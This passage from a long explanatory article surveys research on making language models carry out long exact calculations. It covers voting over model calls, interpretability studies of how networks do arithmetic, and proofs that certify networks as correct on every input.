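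| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs just a few more votes per step. But the steps must be small, because errors accumulate within each call. If a call covered 100 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move, about 37 percent of replies would be entirely correct, and the system would need far more calls to get enough matching replies.

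Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps and estimated what a million steps would cost with each. Reasoning models offered too little extra accuracy to justify their price. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same, unlike in the single-reply tests described earlier. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. For the full run, they required the winning answer to lead by three votes, which meant more than three million calls.

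### Discarding suspicious replies

MAKER also throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format, and samples a new one. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three moves where there should have been one, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

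Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, a million steps would normally include one or two of these. The system had many more when it accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

Even with this filter, step 10,241 took 18 votes to reach the right answer. The prompt lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, and on this step the model often mistook the first disk in a list, number 14, for the top one, which was number 2. Two wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. Meyerson and colleagues found no obvious reason why this step was so much harder than the others, and they acknowledge that a single such step can ruin a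 long run.

### What the surrounding program did

Ordinary code started a new call for every move, inserted the current position into the prompt, counted the votes and passed the winning position to the next call. It also checked that each position contained the disks from 1 to 20 exactly once. The model itself worked out the moves, checked that they were legal and updated the positions, using a strategy that the researchers had written into the prompt.

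The result therefore shows that a system of model calls and code can execute a very long procedure without error. The network in that system never has to keep track of its place in the run or decide how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-line program could also have printed the solution. They chose the puzzle because every move has a known right answer, and they hope to use the method on tasks for which nobody has a program.

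Such tasks need someone to find suitable steps first. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini find the steps as well as carry them out. Some calls split a problem into two simpler ones, some solved the parts, and some voted on the results. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 percent of products of two six-digit numbers. The model can therefore find a workable way to split a problem on its own, though so far only for problems far smaller than the million-move puzzle.

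### Steps on which voting fails

Voting works on the Tower of Hanoi because no step is consistently difficult. In *LEAD*, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé found that OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 percent on any single step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap sides along a row, the model almost always got most steps right. But on a few "hard steps" it was wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong answer, so adding votes makes that answer more certain to win.

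The model usually chose the right move on these steps but copied the row incorrectly. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker from a long block, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Copying is easier in the Tower of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this. The numbers would resemble the labels that helped Gemini with multiplication.

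Their own remedy, also called LEAD, lets the model look ahead. The system first prompts the model for the next move several times. If all the replies agree, it accepts the answer. If not, it prompts for runs of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the position before it. It discards any run that contradicts a move already made, then counts the remaining runs' predictions for the current step as votes until one answer leads by three.

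Starting earlier helps because a step may be hard only when it comes first in a reply. On one step with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle, with a known strategy in the prompt and low reasoning effort.

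| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The length of a task is a poor guide to whether voting will work. With voting, a weaker kind of model completed a million moves of Hanoi, but voting never solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which has fewer than 200 moves. GPT-5.2 with voting failed every time on 15 checkers of each colour but succeeded 96 percent of the time on 16, presumably because the larger puzzle happened to contain no step with a bias strong enough to make voting fail.

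With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for voting. It can also accept a wrong answer if all the initial replies agree on it. To prevent this on the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 initial replies per step. Where there were no hard steps, looking ahead could make results slightly worse. On one size of puzzle, a Qwen model succeeded every time with voting and 84 percent of the time with LEAD.

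The hard steps differed between models, so votes from several models might fix some errors that votes from one model can't. Pushkin and Abbé mention this possibility but don't test it. Before relying on voting, users can check for hard steps by having the model repeat each step in a sample many times. A low average error rate isn't enough, because one step with a consistent wrong answer spoils every run.

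### Carrying the state through 196 calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) instead has one model keep track of the whole run. The task is to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. MD5 scrambles four numbers over 64 rounds, and a single wrong bit changes the result completely, so a model can't guess the answer or get it nearly right.

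Pai and Xian gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a set of tools that each perform one small operation exactly. A complete run needs 196 calls: two to begin, three in each round, and two to finish. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to call them in the right order, copy the four numbers from one call to the next, and put them in their new positions after each round.

Pai and Xian logged 105 runs with this setup. Of these, 34 produced a fingerprint, and 21 of the fingerprints were correct. The success rate is therefore 62 percent among runs that produced a fingerprint and 20 percent among all logged runs. A fair estimate lies between the two, because the researchers broke off some of the other 71 runs during development, while in others the model failed by looping or stopping early. If errors were independent, a 62 percent success rate would correspond to one fatal mistake in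 about 400 calls, and a 20 percent rate to one in about 120. These figures all come from runs with a single hosting company. With another, only two runs produced a fingerprint, and both were wrong.

The model usually failed within the first 24 calls unless the software returned the model's own reasoning to it at every turn. Putting the same text into its visible replies didn't help. A tester who overlooks this setting could easily blame the model for a fault in the surrounding software.

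In another version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with further calls to gpt-oss-120b, taking a majority vote of three on each operation. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors, but it couldn't stop the model from miscopying the four numbers, because a single instance still carried them without a vote. A run with a miscopied number failed even when the researchers corrected every arithmetic error.

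The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong positions after a round. In seven long runs, all unsuccessful, the model also jumped from round 39 to round 48. It had no written counter showing which round came next, whereas Serval's ledger required one on every line. MAKER avoids this kind of mistake because an ordinary loop starts each call, so the model cannot skip one.

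## What trained networks do inside when they calculate

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it is probably following a faulty rule, but the answers alone don't reveal the rule. Researchers can look for it inside the network, where they can inspect every number but have difficulty working out what the numbers mean. They have found loose collections of heuristics in some networks and compact procedures in others, though the two are harder to tell apart than they sound.

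### Reading, changing and tracing

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A neuron is one unit in the small networks inside a transformer's layers, and its activation is a single number.

A probe is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that predicts some quantity, such as the carry into a column, from the network's activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round a circle, even though its activations for the twelve months form one.

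They showed this by copying the activations that carry the result from the August question into a run on an ordinary sum, after which the model tended to answer 14. Across many such swaps, it gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases (including answers exactly 100 too high) and never named a month. This technique, called activation patching, can also locate a fault. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

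A cruder method, ablation, sets some neurons to zero or to their average value. Unlike a probe, both methods can show that a part of the network affects the answer, but only on the inputs tried. A strong intervention may also push the network into a state it never reaches on its own. To steer Llama's answers, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular signals ten times their natural size. Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, acknowledges in a companion article, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that the account is incomplete for this reason.

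A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together do a particular job. To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything else and see whether the behaviour survives, then switch off only the circuit and see whether it disappears. The resulting scores are averages, so a circuit that accounts for 96 percent of a model's performance may still leave out whatever handles the rare inputs on which exactness depends.

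### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 96 percent figure, studied four open language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was a single token, so there were no columns to line up, and the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for most of the performance. Many of them respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. The model outputs the answer with the highest total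 score, so no single rule has to identify it. If the answer is 158, the range leaves 31 candidates, and a rule for results ending in 8 would cut them to 158, 168 and 178.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when a neuron's strongest responses overlapped enough with the rule's predictions. Removing all the neurons matched to one type of rule lowered accuracy from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on problems that fit the rule than on others. The loss was only partial because several other rules still supported the right answer.

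Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause its mistakes. But the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong. Some rules have gaps, so a neuron might respond to most even numbers but not to 226. In saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced a different method.

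This is strong evidence about how these models answer short problems in one pass, but much weaker evidence about how they do long sums with written steps. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule by eye. They note that a model with one token per digit might work differently, since the schoolbook method needs separate digits.

### Adding 36 and 59 by two paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features" that more often correspond to one recognisable thing, and then traced which features influence which others.

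For 36 + 59, the trace splits into two paths:

| Path | What the features respond to in the inputs | How they combine them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36 and a number near 60 | a stored rule for adding numbers of about these sizes | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | a stored entry for 6 + 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95. The two paths together give the most support to 95 because it is closer. The last-digit path resembles the addition table that children memorise, but no step in this account carries a 1 into the tens column.

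When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how the model computed 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths. The model learned to explain addition from human-written text, while training shaped its calculations separately. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence that it follows that method in a single pass.

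The model also uses its stored entry for 6 + 9 in text that doesn't look like a sum. The entry was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal whose volume numbers, added to 1959, give the year of publication. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore has a reusable part for one step of addition, not just a memory of particular sums.

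These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even in those cases it captures only a small part of the computation.

### Adding angles on a clock

The best-known evidence that networks learn procedures comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so eight o'clock plus six hours is two o'clock. Small transformers can score near-perfectly on their training examples long before they do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and other researchers examined a network that had grokked modular addition and found that it was adding angles.

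On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Eight is 240 degrees and six is 180, which makes 420, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, and combine two angles by multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The network can then give each possible answer, with angle γ, the score cos(α + β − γ), which is highest when γ points in the same direction as the sum. On a clock with 100 hours, neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart, and the right answer scores only about 0.2 percent higher than its neighbours, so a little noise could change the result. Using several hands that turn at different speeds widens this gap.

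Large language models seem to use a related code for ordinary numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that they place numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. The position around the coil records remainders, such as the last digit, and the position along its length records size. The paper also reports that the models combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, using a form of the clock method.

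Feucht and colleagues found the neurons that do this kind of work in Llama-3.1-8B. The model represents a sum on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and finds the position on each circle in parallel. For 6 + 8, the example that Goodfire uses, the circles narrow the answer down as follows:

| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum | Numbers from 0 to 99 still possible |
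|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 (4, 14, 24 and so on) |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | the same 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 5 (14, 34, 54, 74, 94) |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 1 (14) |

The circle of period 100 would be enough by itself if the model could read it perfectly. The circles with shorter periods help the model separate the answer from nearby numbers. When Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, the model shifted probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

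They identified 28 such neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of its neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping them and removing the layer's other neurons left accuracy at 86 percent, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. The network also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

This account overlaps with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to even sums fits both descriptions, and Nikankin and colleagues regard the circular codes as one part of a wider mixture. The circular codes are more organised, because their remainders together identify every number in a fixed range. But the model still gets about one sum in twenty wrong, so an organised method inside a network doesn't guarantee exact execution.

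### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared a network that learned to multiply with one that didn't. Both were two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch on the same 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the units digit written first.

The network trained only on questions and answers got about 1 percent of products right, although about 81 percent of its individual digits were correct. Training it for more than four times as long didn't help, and neither did using 12 layers and eight attention heads.

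Researchers trained the other network with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the intermediate steps, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, 360 and the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of these steps, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so by the statistical rule of three, this perfect score is still compatible with up to about 240,000 wrong products.

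To see what the first network failed to learn, take 12 × 34 one column at a time. Each column needs the products of the digit pairs that belong to it, plus the carry:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Column total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

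The column total determines both the digit and the next carry. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle columns combine up to four new products with a carry that depends on all the earlier ones. The first network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits in between. Changing an early digit of the question had too little effect on the network's scores for those four digits. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error, although much better weights exist.

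The successful network divided the work between its two layers. In the first, each attention head attended to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. In the second, heads retrieved this information. For the hundreds digit, for example, they retrieved information about the three products in that column and those that determine the carry. A probe could read the column totals from this network far more accurately than from the one that failed.

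Its code for digits is another version of the clock. The ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. A digit's position records whether it is odd or even and its remainder after division by 5, which together identify it. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2.

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained a third two-layer network on questions and answers, with no written steps but with an extra objective:

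loss = error on the answer + λ × error on the column totals

Here λ sets the weight of the second error. A simple formula attached to two attention heads had to predict the total for each column. This network got 99 percent of products right. Its structure was similar, but one of its heads attended to all the digits needed for a column at once, so networks can reach almost the same accuracy by somewhat different methods.

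The experiment is convincing evidence that training was the obstacle, since two layers are clearly enough to express the calculation. It doesn't show that ordinary training must always fail, and Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95 percent after training on the task. Their extra objective also gives the network the intermediate results of a known algorithm, so this is another case in which a designer divided the calculation into steps.

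Wei disputes the idea that multiplication inherently depends on distant digits. Wei argues that researchers create the difficulty by writing the problem on a single line because transformers read text that way, and that written steps keep this layout, so they only partly help. Wei's grid, described earlier, avoids the difficulty, but transformers trained on it still failed on larger problems, so a better layout isn't always enough. Bai and colleagues' networks show that a transformer can handle the single-line layout if training supplies the right intermediate targets.

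### Recovering a program from the weights

A circuit usually describes what a network does on inputs of one length or form, but an algorithm has to cover all lengths. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore tried to turn trained networks into short programs in a version of RASP, the language for describing transformers (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026).

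One method first translates a trained network's weights into an equivalent program, which can be very long. The translation is exact only if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, behave like a fixed linear formula. The method then removes every part of the program that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables with simple operations such as "find the matching token". One program for finding the most frequent letter in a string shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three.

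Small transformers were trained on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested on strings of 51 to 150. Decompiling a network counted as successful if the resulting program gave the same output as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

| Kind of task | Stayed accurate on longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer strings | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
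| Rules about which strings are allowed | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports the conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when they have learned a short program. But failure to decompile a network is only weak evidence that it uses heuristics, since the method also failed on five networks that did generalize. The 90 percent threshold also allows the program and the network to disagree on up to one input in ten, so proving the program correct wouldn't prove the network correct.

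*MINAR* traces circuits in graph networks down to single connections. It studied a two-layer network that carries out two rounds of the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm and was trained on graphs of at most six nodes. Ten of the network's 18,240 connections, the same ten that theory predicts for the algorithm, were enough to match the whole network's accuracy on graphs of up to 200 nodes. Without them, the network was useless. The network's distances were very close to correct but not exact, and the test covered only nodes within two links of the start.

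A second network learned to find shortest distances and to identify which nodes can be reached from the start. It got every test case right on the second task, but its circuit contained no separate search. It multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.2927, added 2.6463, and marked the node as reachable if the result was high enough. This works as long as unreachable nodes have very large values, as they did in the tests. The network should therefore misclassify a reachable node at the end of a sufficiently long link. A large test set had not revealed this problem, but the circuit makes it easy to see which input to try.

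### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 show how inexact rules can combine into an exact one. Numbers with the right last digit are 10 apart, so the true sum is the one nearest the rough estimate whenever that estimate is off by less than 5. Claude would therefore correctly add any two numbers below 100 if its last-digit path handled all 100 pairs of digits and its estimate was always that close. There are only 10,000 such pairs of numbers, so anyone could check them all.

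A set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm on a range of inputs if the right answer gets the highest score for every input in that range, no matter how many rules there are or how odd they look. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found don't meet this standard because the model gets some problems wrong.

Extending this method to longer numbers is harder. For 20-digit numbers, the rough path would have to estimate a sum of about 10²⁰ to within 5, so it would no longer be rough. Long addition avoids this problem by passing a single carry from column to column, so the precision it needs never grows. A network would have to link its rules for short numbers with something like that carry before they could work at any length.

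The same caution applies to circuits that look like real algorithms. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) explains how an accurate network adds five-digit numbers. The researchers copied its weights into a larger network, which they trained mostly on subtraction, and the new network used the old circuits for both operations. This is good evidence that the circuits are general-purpose, but only for numbers of that size. Shintani's tiny transformers were trained on every possible column in two-digit sums and still failed at three digits. The network that Bai and colleagues examined multiplies two four-digit numbers by gathering products from particular positions, and a fifth digit would require new positions. Llama's circles all repeat after 100, so they can't distinguish 14 from 114, which would explain why some patched answers were exactly 100 too high.

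A program recovered from a network may be correct at every length even if the network itself is not. One of the programs that Huang and colleagues recovered handles brackets that nest at most four deep, the task used earlier to illustrate RASP. It uses the shares of opening and closing brackets in the text so far, including a marker at the start. One unmatched bracket changes the difference between the two shares by about 0.02 after 50 symbols, but by less than 0.007 after 150. Any difference is enough for the program if arithmetic is perfect, but the trained network has to detect smaller differences as the string grows, and it was tested only on strings of up to 150 symbols.

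## Proving that a network is exact on every input

Testing normally can't show that a network makes no mistakes. A proof needs some fact about how the network runs that links its behaviour on tested inputs to its behaviour on untested ones. For example, if each step reads nothing except a small part of an external memory, there are only finitely many different steps to check.

### Why examples alone are not enough

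A certificate is a finite check that proves a network is correct on every input if the network passes. The most obvious candidate is a list of inputs with their correct outputs, chosen so that any network of a given design that gets the whole list right must be right on every input. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) works out how long such a list has to be.

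A network might answer a yes-or-no question about a string of bits, such as whether a proposed sum is correct. Any *t* of those bits can form 2^*t* patterns. For each pattern, the researchers construct a "deceiver", a network that answers correctly on every input except those where the chosen bits form that pattern. Each input contains only one pattern, so it can expose at most one deceiver, and a test set needs at least 2^*t* examples to expose them all. Since *t* can be the length of the whole input, certifying a network on 40-bit inputs requires testing all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible inputs.

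A threshold circuit needs only one extra gate to be a deceiver, and a transformer with an idealised form of attention needs only one extra attention head and six more values per position. Any developer whose network is slightly larger than the task requires therefore faces this problem.

Even a network with a very low error rate can give many wrong answers. There are about a trillion 40-bit inputs, so a network that errs on at most one in a million of them could still get about a million wrong.

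Training might never produce a deceiver, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They trained transformers to recognise correct binary sums, with supervision of the intermediate steps. Some of the networks passed extensive checks without an error but still made mistakes on a large new test set, and different networks often failed on different inputs. The theorem only concerns certificates made of inputs and outputs, so it does not rule out proofs that also use knowledge of how a network runs.

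### A network that forgets the previous column

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) gave the first proof that a learned program is exact on every input. It used the neural programmer-interpreter, a 2015 network that learns when to call smaller programs. The network reads a few cells of a scratchpad, then calls a program, writes a symbol or returns. In the original version, the addition program loops over the columns and the network's internal state carries over from one column to the next, so a longer sum can produce a state that no test has covered.

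Cai and colleagues changed only the training demonstrations, making the addition program call itself after each column. The interpreter resets the internal state to zero at every call, so the network's only information about earlier columns is on the scratchpad. Each call then takes a limited number of steps and involves at most two neighbouring columns.

Every situation that can arise when adding two numbers of the same length, without leading zeros, occurs in at least one of 20,181 sums. A network trained on 200 demonstrations with numbers of at most three digits carried out every step of those sums correctly. It therefore adds any two such numbers correctly, however long they are.

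The version without recursion also correctly added every pair of numbers tested, up to 5,000 digits, so test scores on addition did not distinguish the two networks. Their scores did differ on bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items. After training on lists of two items, the version without recursion sorted 6.7 percent of three-item lists and none with eight or more, while the fully recursive version sorted every list tested, up to 90 items.

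Working out the possible situations can be the hardest part. For quicksort, another sorting method, a single list of ten numbers covers every situation. But an earlier version of the quicksort program, which generalised just as well in tests, was so complicated that Cai and colleagues changed it to make the analysis manageable.

### Sketchpad, one column at a time

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, the system behind the comparison of frontier models described earlier, applies this idea to a general-purpose model. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights that accepts text and images, plus an adapter of 10.2 million extra weights trained for arithmetic. The system does all its working on a digital grid, where each square is blank or holds one digit. An ordinary program, called the runtime, lays out the problem and shows the model three squares as a small picture. It then writes down the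 model's output and moves to the next three squares. The model also receives the name of the current operation, but no record of earlier steps.

To work out 67 × 48, the system first multiplies 67 by 8, which leaves 536 on the sheet. It then multiplies 67 by 4 and adds the result one place further to the left. The hundreds column of this second round takes two forward passes, each of which gives three outputs:

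| Operation | Squares in view | Calculation | Digit | Carry | Next operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 6 (from 67), 4 (from 48), 2 (carry) | 4 × 6 + 2 = 26 | 6 | 2 | add |
| Add | 1 (carry), 6 (the new digit), 5 (from 536) | 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 | 2 | 1 | multiply |

The runtime writes the 2 in the hundreds column, saves the two carries for their next use and moves one column to the left. The full product, 3,216, takes 16 forward passes. Plain addition is simpler. For each column, the model outputs either a signal to stop or a number from 0 to 19, which gives both the digit and the carry.

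Division is harder to fit into three squares, because the next digit of the answer can depend on every digit of the divisor. Sketchpad has the model estimate each digit from the leading digits and then correct the estimate. For the first digit of 4,100 ÷ 59, the model divides 41 by 5 and gets 8. Both 8 × 59 = 472 and 7 × 59 = 413 are more than 410, so the correct digit is 6. The computer scientist Donald Knuth showed that such an estimate is never too low, and is at most two too high if the divisor starts with 5 or more. If the divisor starts with a smaller digit, the system first multiplies both numbers by a factor that makes it start with 5 or more.

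The procedures need 2,446 views. Addition accounts for 242, slightly more than the 200 columns counted at the beginning because squares can also be blank. Multiplication needs 1,553, and subtraction and division together need 651. Square roots and greatest common divisors reuse the same views. Without the adapter, the model gets only 12 views right. Mohsenvand trained the adapter on all 2,446 until it made no errors.

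### From 2,446 views to every length

Mohsenvand proved that if the model is right on all 2,446 views, it carries out these procedures correctly on numbers of any length. If the sheet is correct so far, the next view is one of the 2,446, so the model's output is correct, and the sheet remains correct after the runtime writes that output down. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The converse also holds, since an error on any view that the procedures reach would spoil at least one calculation. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the theorem.

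This argument fails if the model can also read its earlier steps, as it does in chain of thought. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests is then enough. The proof constructs a network for a trivial task, keeping a value unchanged from step to step. The network combines a correct lookup with one attention head that adds a stray contribution to the score of the wrong value:

stray contribution = 4*Rk* / (*s* + *n*)

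Here *R* is the lookup's margin for the right value over the wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens after the first, *k* is how many of those tokens mark a step, and *s* is a constant that the designer chooses. The contribution rises towards 2*R* as the run gets longer, and once it exceeds *R*, the network outputs the wrong value. The designer can delay this for as long as they like by increasing *s*. If the longest test has 100 tokens, a network with *s* set to 305 passes every test, makes its first error at step 152 and stays wrong from then on.

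Raju and Netrapalli suspect that real models have a similar fault, in which attention to irrelevant tokens adds up over a long task. The theorem shows only that a finite set of tests can't rule this fault out, not that any real model has it. Mohsenvand also proved that reading earlier steps is harmless if their effect on the scores always stays small enough. Anyone who proved such a limit for a real model could certify that model despite its chain of thought.

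### Rounding errors

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds numbers, and different devices round differently. Let the margin be the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other token. If rounding changes no score by more than τ, the margin shrinks by at most 2τ, because at worst the correct token's score falls by τ and the other token's score rises by τ.

On the laptop that runs Sketchpad, the smallest margin is 3.02, for 5 + 6 without a carry, so changing each score by less than 1.51 can't change the output. Checking all 2,446 views takes three and a half minutes.

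Some changes to the software are much larger than that. When Mohsenvand compressed an earlier version to four bits per weight, some margins went from +9.4 to −8.9, turning right answers into wrong ones. A certificate therefore covers only the files and hardware used for the check. On a new graphics processor, the software by default rechecks only the tenth of the views with the smallest margins, so users who want the full guarantee have to run the whole check.

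Processing several views together also changes the scores slightly. The largest change in Mohsenvand's tests was 1.09, which is within the limit. But the tests covered only a random sample of possible groupings, so the guarantee is weaker when the system processes views together.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate covers the model's steps but not the runtime, which is a few hundred lines of ordinary code for each procedure. Mohsenvand assumes, without a Lean proof, that the runtime follows the pencil-and-paper methods correctly and shows the model only the listed views. The second assumption has good evidence, since the runtime checks every view as it runs, and 1,000 random problems per procedure produced no unlisted views. Still, a bug in the layout could give a wrong answer even if the model made no mistakes.

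A conversational version of the model writes a short program for the sheet whenever a reply needs an exact calculation. For about 7 percent of new word problems, it wrote the wrong calculation, which the sheet then carried out exactly.

The conversational version is also worse at reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 49.1 percent on questions not used during development, while the original model scored 54.9 percent. That loss of 5.8 points compares with only 1.6 points on the questions used during development. The conversational version did worse even on problems it answered without the sheet, so Mohsenvand attributes the loss to weaker multi-step reasoning.

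### A certificate for running any program

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a finite check to show that a language model can run any computer program. The proof starts from a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step, it reads two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string according to a rule, and moves forward by one. One Lag system with 1,857 rules can simulate any other computer.

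An automated search found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly, with no extra training. At each step, the model receives only the prompt and the next two symbols, so the same step-by-step argument applies. If the string can grow without limit, the model can therefore run any program. Most earlier proofs that transformers can simulate a Turing machine showed that suitable weights exist, whereas this one concerns a particular model that anyone can download.

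Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that language models' reported failures come from poor prompts, not from inherent limits on what the models can compute. This is true in principle, but it is little help to someone who asks for a long sum in plain English. That person would have to encode an addition program as a string of symbols and have the model work through it, probably over very many steps. The researchers also checked only whether the outputs were right and did not measure margins, so the certificate might not hold on other hardware.

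### Proofs that training will succeed

A certificate applies to one network after training. Back de Luca and colleagues instead proved in advance that training will produce exact networks, under conditions that are far from ordinary practice. Their method breaks binary arithmetic into templates, which are rules that each look at one or two bits. Addition needs four for each position:

| Bits in view | What the template does |
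|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | writes 1 |
| 1 and 0 | writes 1 |
| 1 and 1 | writes 0 and produces a carry |
| a carry | moves the carry to the next position |

For 2 + 3, or 10 + 11 in binary, the right-hand digits, 0 and 1, give 1. The left-hand digits, 1 and 1, give 0 and a carry, so the result is 101, which is 5. Carries in longer sums may take several rounds to settle, but the number of rounds is never more than twice the number of bits. For ten-bit numbers, the training set consists only of these templates, which cover more than a million possible pairs of numbers.

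The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a formula for how much training on one input changes a network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, this formula stays fixed during training, so theorists can calculate the average output of many trained copies without training any of them.

A single network may be wrong because of its random starting weights, so the method averages a large group of networks and rounds each output to 0 or 1. For each output bit, the templates that match the input push the average towards the right value. At most one other template interferes slightly with any bit, and it would take at least four to cancel the right signal. Rounding after every step also stops small errors from building up. The required number of networks grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

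Back de Luca and colleagues proved the same for multiplication and for a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is negative. With enough memory, that instruction is sufficient to write any program. The networks learn only to carry out the instruction, and the user supplies the program as part of the input.

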